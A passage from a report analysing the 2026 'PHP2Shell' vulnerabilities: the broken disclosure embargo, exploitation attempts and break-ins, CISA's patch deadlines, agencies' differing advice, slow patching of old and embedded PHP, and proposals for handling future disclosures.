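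Amazon also found one attempt from 17 October, four days before the patch. Its analysts discovered the attempt only on 21 October, when they searched old records, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. Without those records, the first known attempt would have been on 21 October. The attacker might have learned of the flaws from somebody in the embargo or found them independently. It is unknown whether the attacker used AI.

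### Three days that ended on the eighth

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report an exploitable flaw |
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit PHP on an Amazon honeypot |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak, and the PHP team gives notice of a release |
| 21 October | The patch comes out at 14:00 UTC, and CISA urges organisations to install it immediately |
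| 23 October | The security company CrowdStrike reports that it has seen no successful exploitation |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalog |
| 29 October | Deadline for federal agencies |

Administrators had less than a day between the notice and the patch. CISA's call on 21 October was advice, and the compulsory deadline came only with the KEV listing:

5 days from patch to listing + 3 days from listing to deadline = 8 days

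An agency that waited for the order could therefore remain exposed for eight days after the patch and still comply. By then, 12 days would have passed since the first known attempt.

CISA could perhaps have listed the flaws sooner. It had seen no exploitation when it published its advice on 21 October, but Amazon released its findings that evening. Under its criteria, CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including those against honeypots. A listing on 22 October would have moved the deadline to 25 October. But CISA has to verify such evidence, and according to Teknófilo's *PHP2Shell ya se explota en ataques* (2026), it had not published full details of the attacks when it listed the flaws.

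The listing also required forensic triage, as MeriTalk (2026) reports. Amazon recommended that investigators search their logs back to at least 17 October.

### Millions of attempts and very few break-ins

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large number of websites, gave these figures for the attempts it had seen:

| Period | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ten hours before the announcement | Thousands |
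| First 45 minutes afterwards | Tens of thousands |
| Within two hours | Hundreds of thousands |
| By the next morning | Millions |

On 23 October, CrowdStrike said it had seen testing, probing and failed attempts, but no successful exploitation, either in real attacks or on its honeypots. This is compatible with Cloudflare's account, which counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. One person with a script can make a million attempts, and many will reach servers that are already patched or sit behind a filter.

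The flaws were also hard to exploit reliably. According to CrowdStrike, an attacker has to adapt the exploit to the target's version of PHP, its application and its supporting software. Servers also commonly randomise where programs sit in memory, which makes it hard to predict where to find the data an exploit needs. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), said that most public exploits did not work reliably on real systems and that many were "vibe coded", meaning largely written by AI. AI therefore probably increased the number of attempts more than the number of successes, at least in the first days.

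Neither company could see the whole internet. If one attempt in a million works and attackers make five million, they would break into five servers, and CrowdStrike might not be watching any of them. Successful attacks can also be hard to recognise. The security company Sophos reported one, then withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scans and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

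CrowdStrike's finding was soon out of date. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) reports that the researcher Adel Karimi documented a successful attack on a honeypot around 26 October, and that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed it. The honeypot's configuration made the attack easier than it would be on many real servers, but VulnCheck built an exploit that worked on several PHP versions with memory randomisation switched on.

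Attacks on real organisations followed. Check Point, which makes security gateways, reported campaigns against its own products from 30 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the attackers installed backdoors and tools for destroying virtual machines. Cybernews' *PHP security Groundhog Day* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers breached a network affiliated with the US government and that a security company identified dozens of compromised firewalls. None of these accounts establishes whether the attackers used AI.

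### What the agencies told people to do

| Agency | Advice |
|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Before the patch: monitor PHP applications and prepare to update |
| Britain's NCSC | Consider taking a system offline if an immediate fix is not feasible |
| CERT-EU | Consider isolating internet-facing applications that cannot get the patch immediately |
| CISA and the National Security Agency | Patch immediately, or take the system offline |
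| JPCERT/CC, Japan's response team | Test the update sufficiently, then install it promptly |

The Australian alert was unusual because it came before a fix was available, as iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) points out. The American advice was the firmest. CISA also told organisations to take unsupported versions of PHP offline, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* (2026). Japan's response team put more emphasis on testing, although Infobae's *Amazon detectó intentos de explotación de PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that it also recommended switching websites off in extreme cases.

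#### Was it right to go offline?

Dutch government services, French public bodies, London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia took sites down. Some experts judged the threat overblown in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), published about three weeks later. Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins and had seen no intelligence suggesting mass exploitation, but warned that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

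The shutdowns were not necessarily a mistake, because on the morning of 21 October administrators knew that attackers might have an exploit and that there was no patch, but not how rarely the exploit would work. Closing an information page for a few hours does little harm, but closing a service that people use to report crimes or claim benefits does much more. Once the patch was available, only organisations that could not install it had a strong reason to stay offline.

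Australia's cyber agency took down its own website, which carried its guidance on the flaws. Agencies that may need to follow their own advice should also publish it somewhere that does not depend on the same software.

### Notice, filters and old versions

The advance notice gave administrators time to prepare, even though it did not describe the flaws. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised them to list every copy of PHP, find out who updates each one, ask hosting companies about their plans and schedule maintenance for just after 14:00 UTC. The PHP team evidently found such warnings worthwhile, because it gave a day's notice again before fixing 18 more flaws on 19 November. Seven were critical, but attackers could exploit them only in unusual configurations.

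It also helped that the team had privately given the patch to Linux distributions, the organisations that package software for most web servers, and Debian had updates ready quickly, according to Linuxiac's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution, Emergency Fixes Released* (2026). Administrators who relied on one popular volunteer-run source of PHP packages had to wait or switch to another source.

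Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Cloudflare provided firewall rules to all its customers, including those on free plans. These rules block requests that resemble known attacks, so they protected sites whose owners had not yet heard of the flaws. Sites still needed the patch, because attackers changed their requests to get past the filters, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026), and Cloudflare had to keep updating the rules. The attack figures don't show how many break-ins the rules prevented, since most attempts would have failed anyway.

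Patching was slow overall. On 19 November, 29 days after the release, more than half of the over 50 million exposed servers still lacked the patch, according to Censys, an internet-scanning company cited in the Cybernews report. The Censys total is uncertain, because Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives much lower estimates of about two million to more than five million exposed machines.

The share without the patch is also uncertain. Some distributions add a fix to an old version of PHP without changing its version number, so a scanner may count a patched server as vulnerable. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) also warns that one machine can have several copies of PHP, and that administrators must restart PHP after updating it. Someone who checks the wrong copy may think a vulnerable server is safe. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026)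 reports that many administrators made scanning harder by hiding their version numbers. This denies attackers a detail they need, but may also hide it from an organisation's own scanner.

Old software probably explains much of the delay. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. The PHP team made an exception and published fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but only as source code, which administrators had to build into a working program or obtain through a supplier. The project published no fixes for older versions, so their owners had to move to a newer version of PHP to get the emergency patch, and possibly rewrite parts of their websites.

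### PHP inside other products

An administrator can patch a web server directly, but a firewall's owner usually has to wait for the manufacturer to release a patch. The owner may not know that the firewall contains PHP. CISA warned that PHP is often part of other software and may not be directly visible, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026). Advance notice, a list of web servers and a filter in front of the public website do little to protect such a firewall.

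The confirmed break-ins fit this pattern. Card said they mainly involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Closing those pages to outsiders would have blocked this route even if the owners didn't know the firewalls used PHP. With a software bill of materials from the manufacturer, owners would also have known which devices to check.

Some products will remain vulnerable for years because nobody maintains them. Federal agencies face the same difficulty with contractor-run systems. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) notes that agencies had to work with suppliers and hosting companies to find affected products and confirm that they were patched. It is unclear how many had done this by 29 October.

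### Who should hear first

OpenAI responded to the emergency by proposing a five-stage process for handling serious flaws in widely used software, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Maintainers and researchers would first confirm the flaw and test a fix, using AI to look for ways around it. They would then give selected distributors, hosting companies and security vendors early access, bring in governments, tell a wider group of operators, and help everyone install the patch after its release. Maintainers would decide who gets early access.

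This resembles what happened with PHP. OpenAI and its partners had contacted CISA and other government bodies before the flaws became public. A wider circle would let more manufacturers prepare updates for products with PHP inside them, but it would also make a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99^(number of recipients)

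If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. The 1% is invented, but the PHP embargo broke in several places within a day. One remedy is to tell most recipients only shortly before the release, so they have less time to leak. Another is to state the embargo in every message, since the consultant who posted the CVE numbers had heard that there was none.

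OpenAI also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to patch systems they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This could repair some forgotten servers that notices and deadlines would not reach. But it would also mean breaking into a live system whose condition nobody knows, and an exploit as unreliable as those for PHP might crash the server instead of repairing it.
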